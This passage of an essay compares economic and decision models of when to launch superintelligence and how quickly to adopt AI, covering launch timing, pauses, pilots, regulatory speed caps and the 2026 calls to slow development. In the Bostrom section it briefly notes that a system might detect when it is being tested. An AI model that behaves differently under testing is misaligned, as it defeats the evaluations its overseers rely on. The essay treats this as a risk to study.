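| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
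| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still fast enough for waiting to help.

Discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the further off they are, usually moves the best launch date later because the centuries of extra life count for less. With a starting risk of 50% and research that lowers it by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the best plan is again to launch at once. When the expected improvement is large enough, discounting moves the best date earlier, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. But even an enormous improvement doesn't always justify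 an immediate launch, since people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot, so Bostrom tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. With a starting risk of 50%, research that lowers it by 10% a year, the same discounting and a doubled quality of life, the best wait grows from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even this more cautious planner then launches with about a 21% risk of killing everyone.

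### Hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow again as the easiest problems run out.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI arrives, until the rapid progress ends. If the planner could also bring AGI forward, it would be even better to skip the five-year wait and begin the 1.3-year pause immediately. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should reach the capability quickly, then slow down before full deployment.

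His reasons for expecting a burst of progress are plausible, but he has no data on how large it would be. Researchers might also learn less than he hopes from a system that can detect when someone is testing it. If the burst didn't happen, planners would have one less reason to hurry, although people would still die while they waited.

In another version of the model, planners don't know the risk and learn about it from tests. Their best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. As Bostrom points out, tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

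He also lists ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to secret military projects or to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

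### Future generations, and today's systems

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people who are already alive. His 2003 paper on delays to technological development included future generations, and he later summarized it as showing that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction.

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. A rough calculation can assume that a launch would have saved all of them and that each life counts equally. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If 100 billion future people count as well, a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points is enough, so including them would change whether a delay is worthwhile in many cases.

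Delay can also be bad for future generations if it leaves the world exposed for longer to nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Bostrom cites a simple 2021 model by Binder, in which waiting is better as long as the proportional yearly increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly chance of some other catastrophe. If that yearly chance is 0.1%, an 80% chance of a safe launch has to rise to at least 80.08% over the year. At that level of risk, waiting is better under the model unless safety research has almost stopped.

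All these calculations concern the launch of a superintelligence. Bostrom's 97% has no bearing on whether a hospital should install a sepsis alarm, which wouldn't give anyone 1,400 years of life. His argument matters for ordinary adoption mainly because adoption affects AI development. The campaigner in the first section objected to a law firm's careful use of AI because the firm's fees would help pay for more advanced models. On Bostrom's figures, an earlier launch saves lives if the risk is low, and in that case the same fees count in favour of the firm's plan.

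### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% or 2% chance of killing everyone for each year of use. He says that he made up the figures for the risk. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

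(value of a year of life) / (a year's consumption) < (growth rate) / (yearly risk)

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the left side is about 6. With a 1% risk, the right side is 10 and people should use the AI. With a 2% risk, the right side is 5 and they should switch it off immediately.

As people grow richer, the left side rises, because extra money adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a yearly risk of 1%, people should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57%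 richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

The results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, an average American's life today scores 6 on Jones's scale. Infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so it makes little sense to risk those 6 points to gain one more.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

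| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Extinction would take away years of life and longer lives would add them, so the limit on how much wealth can benefit people doesn't apply to those extra years. This agrees with Bostrom's results. The case for accepting a large risk depends on AI giving people much longer lives, and someone who expects it only to make them richer should be far more cautious.

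In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. The apparent conflict with Bostrom's 2003 conclusion arises because Jones's planner has to adopt the AI now or never. If the planner could wait until the risk was lower, future generations could still have the long lives. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, includes pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code, and in the new version some pause is best in certain cases.

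### Whether standing still is safe

In Jones's model, people face no danger of extinction if they don't use the AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) drop that assumption. They distinguish state risk, which people face for as long as they live with a dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new technology.

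State risk accumulates over time, so stagnation is dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and no chance of surviving for ever. It can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. Faster progress helps by shortening each dangerous period. If a dangerous decade's developments take five years instead, people face about half the risk.

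Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the risk might fall. In a poor society extra consumption is worth a lot, so people accept dangerous technologies. As they grow richer, they have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls. In the model, permanent survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner balances consumption against safety optimally, though the planner may care little about the distant future.

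They illustrate this with a simulation that starts in about 1949. In it, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today, rises until around the middle of this century and then declines, which leaves humanity with about a 65% chance of surviving forever from now on. Moving all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If the jump had more than about a 1.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would do more harm than good. Anyone who uses the model to argue for building AGI sooner therefore has to believe that launching it would be very safe.

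The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up but protective measures don't, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Faster AI development could resemble this if laws and safety research didn't keep pace, although AI might also speed up safety research.

*Existential Risk and Growth* reaches weaker conclusions about transition risk. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk. A later version of the paper, quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth increases transition risk if the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. That might describe several companies racing to AGI. Even so, the December 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above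 zero and may well be high.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, it might be better to stop growing. The simulation gives this some support over the medium term. A world that stopped growing when its annual risk was 0.1% would take about 430 years to accumulate the 35% risk that the growing world faces over its entire future. Stagnation still ends in catastrophe eventually, but someone who cares mostly about the next few generations may find that acceptable.

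In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, a commenter pointed out that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Wealth wouldn't make them safer without some agreement between them. This objection matters a good deal for AI, since companies and governments often cite competition as their reason for hurrying.

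### A ban, or tools without AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they call for a global ban. According to Bostrom, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Still, they seem to want to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

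Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. Under his own formula, a 99% risk is too high to justify launching. In his timing model without discounting, a starting risk of 99% justifies waiting 16 years if research lowers it by 10% a year, 36 years if the rate is 1%, and for ever if research achieves nothing. A long ban can therefore make sense even for people who care only about those now alive, if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe and safety research is slow.

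Bostrom replies that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies anyway. That is true of everyone now living, but a supporter of the ban can answer that people who die of old age usually leave children, friends and work that others carry on, which extinction would prevent. Someone who cares about those things will accept less risk than the formula allows. The ban would still cause great losses. More than 2 billion people would die during a 36-year wait, and a superintelligence might have saved some of them. A ban on algorithm research would probably also hold back many harmless tools.

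Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to avoid much of that loss. He would ban systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence at a level that matches or exceeds the best humans. Systems with only one or two of these properties could continue under rules suited to their risk. He would enforce the ban with limits on computing power, which governments could check because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also be liable for any harm they caused, even without proof of negligence.

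A highly capable system that only answered questions could still be legal under his rules, although it might count as AGI on the broader definition in the first section.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. For example, medicine already has researchers, and better tools would help them work faster. He wants these tools to come with guarantees, such as a mathematical proof that a person can switch the system off, though programmers can currently prove such things only for short programs. He concedes that cures would arrive later and that this is a real loss. But he thinks waiting is much better than rushing, because people can still build AGI once it is safe, and "almost everyone" will be there to benefit.

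Whether almost everyone would benefit depends on how long they wait. After 20 years, about 1.2 billion people would have died, or 15% of those now alive. But Aguirre's proposal might lower that number. Bostrom finds that a longer wait for superintelligence makes sense if medicine improves without it. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, a cure for ageing before the launch would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he doubts that AI short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

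Aguirre expects even AI tools to help with weapons and fraud, displace many workers and manipulate people for profit. He asks whether society can manage all this and answers "maybe". Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make tools more autonomous, so they would be under constant pressure to cross the line he draws.

### Benefits that people have measured

So far, researchers have measured much smaller benefits than a cure for ageing or growth of 10% a year. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

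Even when AI writes the code, someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and these steps may now limit output. A firm that would make ten releases a year without AI would make about thirteen with it, but judging by download figures, users probably wouldn't miss the extra three much. The loss from going without AI could grow as firms reorganise their work. Jones cites research by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on how growth may slow at first while organisations adjust to AI, much as it did with electricity.

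Medicine offers stronger evidence that holding off on AI can do harm. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan's cancer risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings with almost no increase in false alarms.

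At those rates, a programme that screened 100,000 women without the AI would find about 140 fewer cancers. Finding a cancer earlier doesn't always save a life, because some tumours would never have caused harm, and an effect on deaths takes many years to measure. But the trial directly compared screening without the AI to careful adoption, in which a radiologist still read every scan.

A government that followed Aguirre's proposal could keep the mammography software, which does one narrow job under a doctor's supervision. Coding tools would be a harder case, because companies are making them more general and autonomous, and programmers increasingly let them run unsupervised.

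## How fast to adopt when the harms are unknown

Someone who agrees that going without AI has serious drawbacks still has to decide how quickly to adopt it. A hospital can install a new system in every ward tomorrow, wait a few years, or try it in one ward first. The best choice depends mostly on how people would discover any harm the system causes and whether they could then stop using it.

### A two-period example

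People can learn about a technology's harms by deploying it and seeing what happens, or by waiting without deploying it further, perhaps while researchers finish their experiments. If adoption is irreversible, meaning that people can't undo it when they discover it was a mistake, they have a reason to delay, because delay keeps the choice open until they know more. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

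Suppose a country can use an AI system during two periods of a few years each. There is a 70% chance that the system is harmless, in which case full use is worth +10 per period, and a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case full use is worth −30 per period. On average, one period of full use is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2. The two periods count equally, and anyone in a position to learn whether the system is harmful finds out for certain at the end of the first.

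| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully, with no way back | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Wait, if time reveals the harm | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot at one-tenth scale, with a way back | −0.2 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Pilot at one-tenth scale, with no way back | −0.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Adopt fully, with a way back | −2 | 7 | 5 |

Waiting is worth 7 if time reveals whether the system is harmful, because the country then adopts only in the 70% of cases where it is harmless. A country that had to decide permanently at the start could do no better than refuse, which is worth 0, so the option value is 7. If the harm can be discovered only through use, the country learns nothing by waiting, so it faces the same losing bet in the second period and declines again.

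The pilot's average loss in the first period is 0.2, a tenth of the loss from full use. If the pilot can't be reversed, a harmful one continues through the second period, which adds another 0.9 to the average loss. A pilot is a good plan for a country that doesn't know whether time will reveal the harm or only use will. If time would have revealed it, the reversible pilot is only 0.2 worse than waiting, but if only use reveals it, the pilot is 6.8 better.

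Full adoption is worth −4 if it cannot be reversed and +5 if it can, so the ability to withdraw, which the working definition of safe adoption requires, is worth 9 in this example. But the example favours pilots by assuming that a pilot in a tenth of the country reveals as much as full adoption. Economists who have modelled the problem reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about learning.

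### Learning only by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; journal version 2024) assumes that people learn about a new technology over time, however little they use it. In its model, the economy has many sectors, each of which starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will one day cause a disaster in every sector using it, and some of those sectors will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. They also assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it.

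If the flaw exists, the disaster has the same chance of striking each year, so every quiet year makes the flaw less likely. In their illustration, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The chance of a flaw falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40. A planner acting for society switches a sector to the new technology once

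extra output this year > (chance of a flaw) × (yearly chance that it strikes) × (chance of getting stuck) × (loss from being stuck)

Sectors where a flaw would do little damage adopt the technology first, and others follow as the chance of a flaw falls. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

More surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. In the illustration, the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. Faster improvement makes a later disaster worse. It also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices only a small part of them. (Delay costs far more in Bostrom's timing models, which count the people who die in the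 meantime.)

This result applies more to the end of the process than to the beginning. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years in the faster case and 18 in the slower one, because the faster technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. These long waits also depend on their assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it starts out 30% better, the safest sectors should switch immediately. A tool that already outperforms current practice, as the Swedish breast-screening software did, is closer to that case.

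In this model, companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with more harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy.

### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI. Its model has two periods, like the example above. If a system is harmful, the chance that people find out in the first period equals the fraction of full scale at which they use it, so using it at one-tenth scale gives a 10% chance of discovering the harm.

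If adoption is reversible, a country should adopt fully at once as long as

chance of harm < (1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b)

where b is the benefit of a period's use, d is the damage if the system is harmful, and δ is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.) In the example, b is 10, d is 40 and δ is 1, so the limit is 40%. Without learning it would be 25%. A country that puts the chance of harm at 30% should therefore adopt everywhere immediately, although it expects to lose 2 in the first period, because it can use what it learns in the second.

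A small pilot does badly under this assumption. If a pilot at one-tenth scale reveals no harm, the chance that the system is harmful falls only from 30% to about 28%. That is still too high for the country to go ahead, so it has lost 0.2 without any benefit. Starting at half scale is worth 1.5, and at full scale 5.

If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. The table gives the best first-period scale for the example's payoffs under Gans's assumptions.

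| Chance of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 67% |
| 26% | None | Full | 47% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

At 20%, adoption looks good on average, but the country initially limits it in case the first users reveal a problem. At 26%, adoption looks slightly bad on average, but the country should still start at about half scale because it may learn that the system is safe.

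Gans also points out that people have less need to learn about a harm if they can limit it. Suppose better defences cut the loss from full use of a harmful system from 30 to 20 a period. Full use would then be worth +1 a period on average, and the value of knowing before the second period whether the system is harmful would fall from 7 to 6. He also recommends public funding for alternative ways of building AI. A regulator who discovers that the dominant design is harmful can't do much if nobody has developed another.

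Gans could agree with Acemoglu and Lensman about how bad the harms would be and still give the opposite advice. Their disagreement is partly empirical, and which side is right probably depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, but he thinks they work less well where AI interacts with human behaviour, because people may respond differently once a system is in wide use.

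### Testing first, then deciding

Regulators and developers may also disagree about the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, assume that the developer is more optimistic than society and that the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs. A larger test is more likely to produce information, but with diminishing returns:

chance of learning = (users in the test / users needed for certainty)^α, with α below 1

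If α is one half and certainty requires nationwide adoption, a one-tenth pilot has a 32% chance of settling the question. The pilot in the example is then worth 2.0, compared with −0.2 under Gans's assumption and 6.8 if a pilot reveals everything. The payoffs and the chance of harm are the same in all three cases, so the case for a pilot depends heavily on how much we can learn from a small trial.

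Economists usually recommend taxing activities that harm others. Guerreiro and colleagues explain why taxes work badly here. If the regulator charges the developer for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too soon. If the regulator charges in advance and adjusts the bill for the developer's beliefs, optimists pay more, so developers have a reason to pretend to be pessimists.

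Limits on the number of users avoid both problems. The regulator allows full release if the expected benefits are large enough. Otherwise, she requires a test with a limited number of users. She allows more users when the information is worth more, and fewer when each extra user adds more expected harm. She then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order developers to withdraw it. In the model, this produces the best outcome for society, as judged by society's own beliefs about the risks.

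The conclusion changes if release is irreversible. Guerreiro and colleagues represent this as a case in which only the first period counts, so a test can't improve any later decision. The regulator should then skip testing, approve systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, and forbid the rest. This assumption is stricter than the one in the two-period example, where even an irreversible pilot is worth 5.9 because the country is stuck with only a tenth of the harm and can still decide about the other nine tenths. Forbidding the test makes more sense for a system that would spread beyond it, such as one that the first users could copy and pass on.

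### A speed limit that moves

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning by use and by waiting at the same time. In their model, a firm can scale a technology up but not back down. The firm may learn more than the regulator, who doesn't know what it will learn or how quickly. They recommend the following policy.

1. The regulator works out how far she would scale up the technology at each date if she controlled it herself and had only her own information.
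2. She forbids the firm to exceed that level, but lets it do as it likes below it without paying anything.
3. She adjusts the cap as use or the passage of time gives her new information.

The firm in this model gains more than society does from success, or suffers less from failure, so it is keener to expand. If it stays below the cap, it has a reason for caution that society would share. If it expands to the cap, the regulator gets the level she would have chosen. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that she doesn't, and no policy can do better than her own plan. The cap therefore guarantees her at least the value of running the technology herself, and no other policy guarantees more. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that she would still have reason to follow at every later stage.

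The guarantee holds whatever the firm privately learns and whatever its preferences are, as long as it knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing as society to gamble. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful. The regulator is assumed to know how much society would gain or lose at each scale, and what kinds of evidence she may receive. Finally, they assume that the technology can't be scaled back and that nobody can evade the cap.

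The decision depends heavily on the regulator's starting probability of harm. Suppose only use reveals the harm, and the regulator must either refuse the system or allow an irreversible one-tenth pilot. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 30% values the pilot at 5.9 and should allow it, while one who puts it at 70% values it at −0.9 and should forbid it. Both can follow Koh and Sanguanmoo's method perfectly, and the theorem doesn't settle which of them is right. The theorem therefore helps a regulator who is unsure about a company but doesn't resolve the deep uncertainty in premise 1.

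An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows why a hard limit on development can be safer than a tax that rises in proportion to it. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, arrive all at once after a long period in which nothing goes wrong. During that period the developer becomes a little more confident each year, and it continues when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Under the tax, society's worst-case loss has no upper bound, whereas a hard limit stops the developer however confident it has become.

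### Piloting early and committing late

A firm can have good reason to start small even if its AI system harms nobody. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait, while outside developers keep improving the technology. Full deployment earns money immediately, but the firm can't recover the cost, and its system may benefit from only part of the later improvements. A pilot earns nothing directly, but staff learn how to prepare data, check results and redesign their work, which makes later deployment more profitable.

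In one of Tewari's illustrations, the quality of the best available AI is 1 today and averages 1.8 in the next period, and a system installed now would capture 20% of the improvement. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If average future quality is 2.4 instead, full deployment is worth 0.016 and the pilot 0.726. Better future models make AI more valuable to the firm but also give it more reason not to commit to today's version. If the firm can easily replace the model inside its system and so captures 80% of the improvement, full deployment is worth 0.358 at an average future quality of 1.8, more than either alternative.

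Tewari therefore thinks a pilot has to build skills that remain useful when the model changes. Firms may learn almost nothing from a polished demonstration tied to one supplier's current product. He also wants firms to state beforehand which results would lead them to deploy or give up, much as the hospital in the first section set a limit on missed cases.

Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI, and his figures are illustrations, not estimates. The larger limitation for the argument about safe adoption is that he counts only the firm's own payoff, so a company could run an excellent pilot by his standards and learn nothing about the harm its system does to outsiders.

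### Staged release in practice

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic did so with its Claude Mythos model, which it released only to a limited group under Project Glasswing. Financial regulators have more experience with limited trials. Since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, more than 50 regulators have let firms try products on a limited number of customers under supervision. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

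Project Glasswing is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept the first stage of a test-then-decide policy. It is weaker evidence that a developer will accept the second stage, in which somebody has to withdraw a system that does badly. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an unregulated developer also runs tests when it is worried enough, but it exposes more people to the system than society would want, and afterwards releases some systems that a regulator would withdraw. A company that designs its own test and judges the results has the same incentives.

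### The calls to slow development

During 2026 the debate about speed moved from adoption to development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Nobody currently has the means to slow all the leading companies together, so the signatories made an argument from option value. They asked for "the option to buy time" rather than an immediate slowdown.

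By August the pace seemed to have dropped a little. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, under which drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though he noted the companies had no formal agreement. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models across the industry.

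In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards, and international coordination on the rate of progress, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

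Koh and Sanguanmoo's model gives a good reason to support the evaluators. A cap guarantees a regulator what she could achieve with her own information. If evaluators inside the companies tell her more, that guarantee can improve, even if she never learns everything the companies know. This also strengthens the case for building government capacity early, since an agency needs people who can understand what the evaluators report.

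In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a more specific limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), companies would agree not to pass a set score until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. The plan resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving cap, but they assume that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced. Pachocki concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. He didn't name a first threshold, and the companies had no binding agreement.

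On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. The company was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. The delay is therefore modest, but people are working on the risks in the meantime and the end date depends on what they find, which are the features that make waiting useful in the models.

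Amodei also proposed principles for a federal law, because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind everyone. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before release, and a regulator could ban a model that proved too dangerous. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the principles a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

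### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from the outputs of American models and from American companies' published ideas and proven methods, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down.

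ChinaTalk distinguishes two ways to slow down. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies kept developing models at full speed but delayed their release, the real gap might stay the same or widen. The delay would give people more time to test each model, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities. These conclusions depend on how much Chinese companies rely on following American ones. If they could keep up their present pace alone, they would catch up after six or seven months without American progress.

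Critics have also called the September agreement a cartel. Rivals who jointly agree to improve their products more slowly deserve suspicion, and the public can't easily tell whether they are acting for safety or to avoid competing. A law with independent evaluators would be easier to trust than a private agreement, although the same companies would lobby over its terms. Anthropic published its November essay 11 days after a stock market flotation that raised $81.3 billion. Investors therefore had a reason to dislike the delay, but the company also had a reason to look responsible.

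The companies kept launching products after September. Anthropic made a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, generally available on 7 October, and OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface the same day. IBTimes Australia remarks that this didn't look like a pause. But a company can consistently slow the development of more capable models while selling its current ones, and people would learn from using the systems they already had.

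Slower development might speed up adoption. In Tewari's model, firms hold back from full deployment partly because they expect much better models soon. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, a technology that improves more slowly reaches full adoption earlier. The campaigner who objected to the law firm's fees would also have less reason to object if a law limited how quickly companies could build more dangerous models. So people who want slower development can still support adopting today's tools, and slower development may remove one of the main reasons for refusing them.

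Some people doubt that waiting would teach us much. The best-known earlier proposal, a 2023 open letter, asked companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that it had been premature, partly because scaling up had since taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers, which a pause would have delayed. But waiting can help even if it reveals nothing new, because it gives people time to write laws and develop defences. Political institutions are slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In a version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model where harms become easier to prevent over time, a moving cap is still the best policy.

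### Which harms a pilot can reveal

A pilot works best for detecting harms that are common, appear quickly and affect the people taking part. A ward that tries out a sepsis alarm should notice within weeks if the alarm misses half the cases.

Detecting rare harms takes much larger trials. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. It would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance, and somebody would still have to recognise the case and connect it to the system.

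A short trial with many users can miss slow harms, and so can a long trial with few. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for side effects that appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough. A school could try an AI tutor for a term and find that marks improved, without learning whether pupils would write worse in five years.

Other harms depend on how many people adopt AI. If one law firm automates the work of its junior staff, they can look for jobs at other firms, but not if every firm does the same. A pilot at one firm wouldn't reveal this problem. A small trial can also make a useful system look bad. Gans suggests that AI in education might at first make pupils harder to assess and less motivated, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn.

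A pilot is most dangerous when the harm doesn't shrink with the number of users. If a system can design pathogens, one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the harmful system in the two-period example causes the full loss of 30 even at one-tenth scale. The pilot then loses 8.3 on average in the first period. If the country can withdraw the system completely afterwards, the expected gain in the second period is 7, which leaves a total of −1.3. If it can't withdraw the system, the total is −10.3. People have to learn what they can about such a system in the laboratory. If laboratory work can't settle whether it is harmful, the country does better to refuse even the pilot.

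## Who should adopt AI first, and for what

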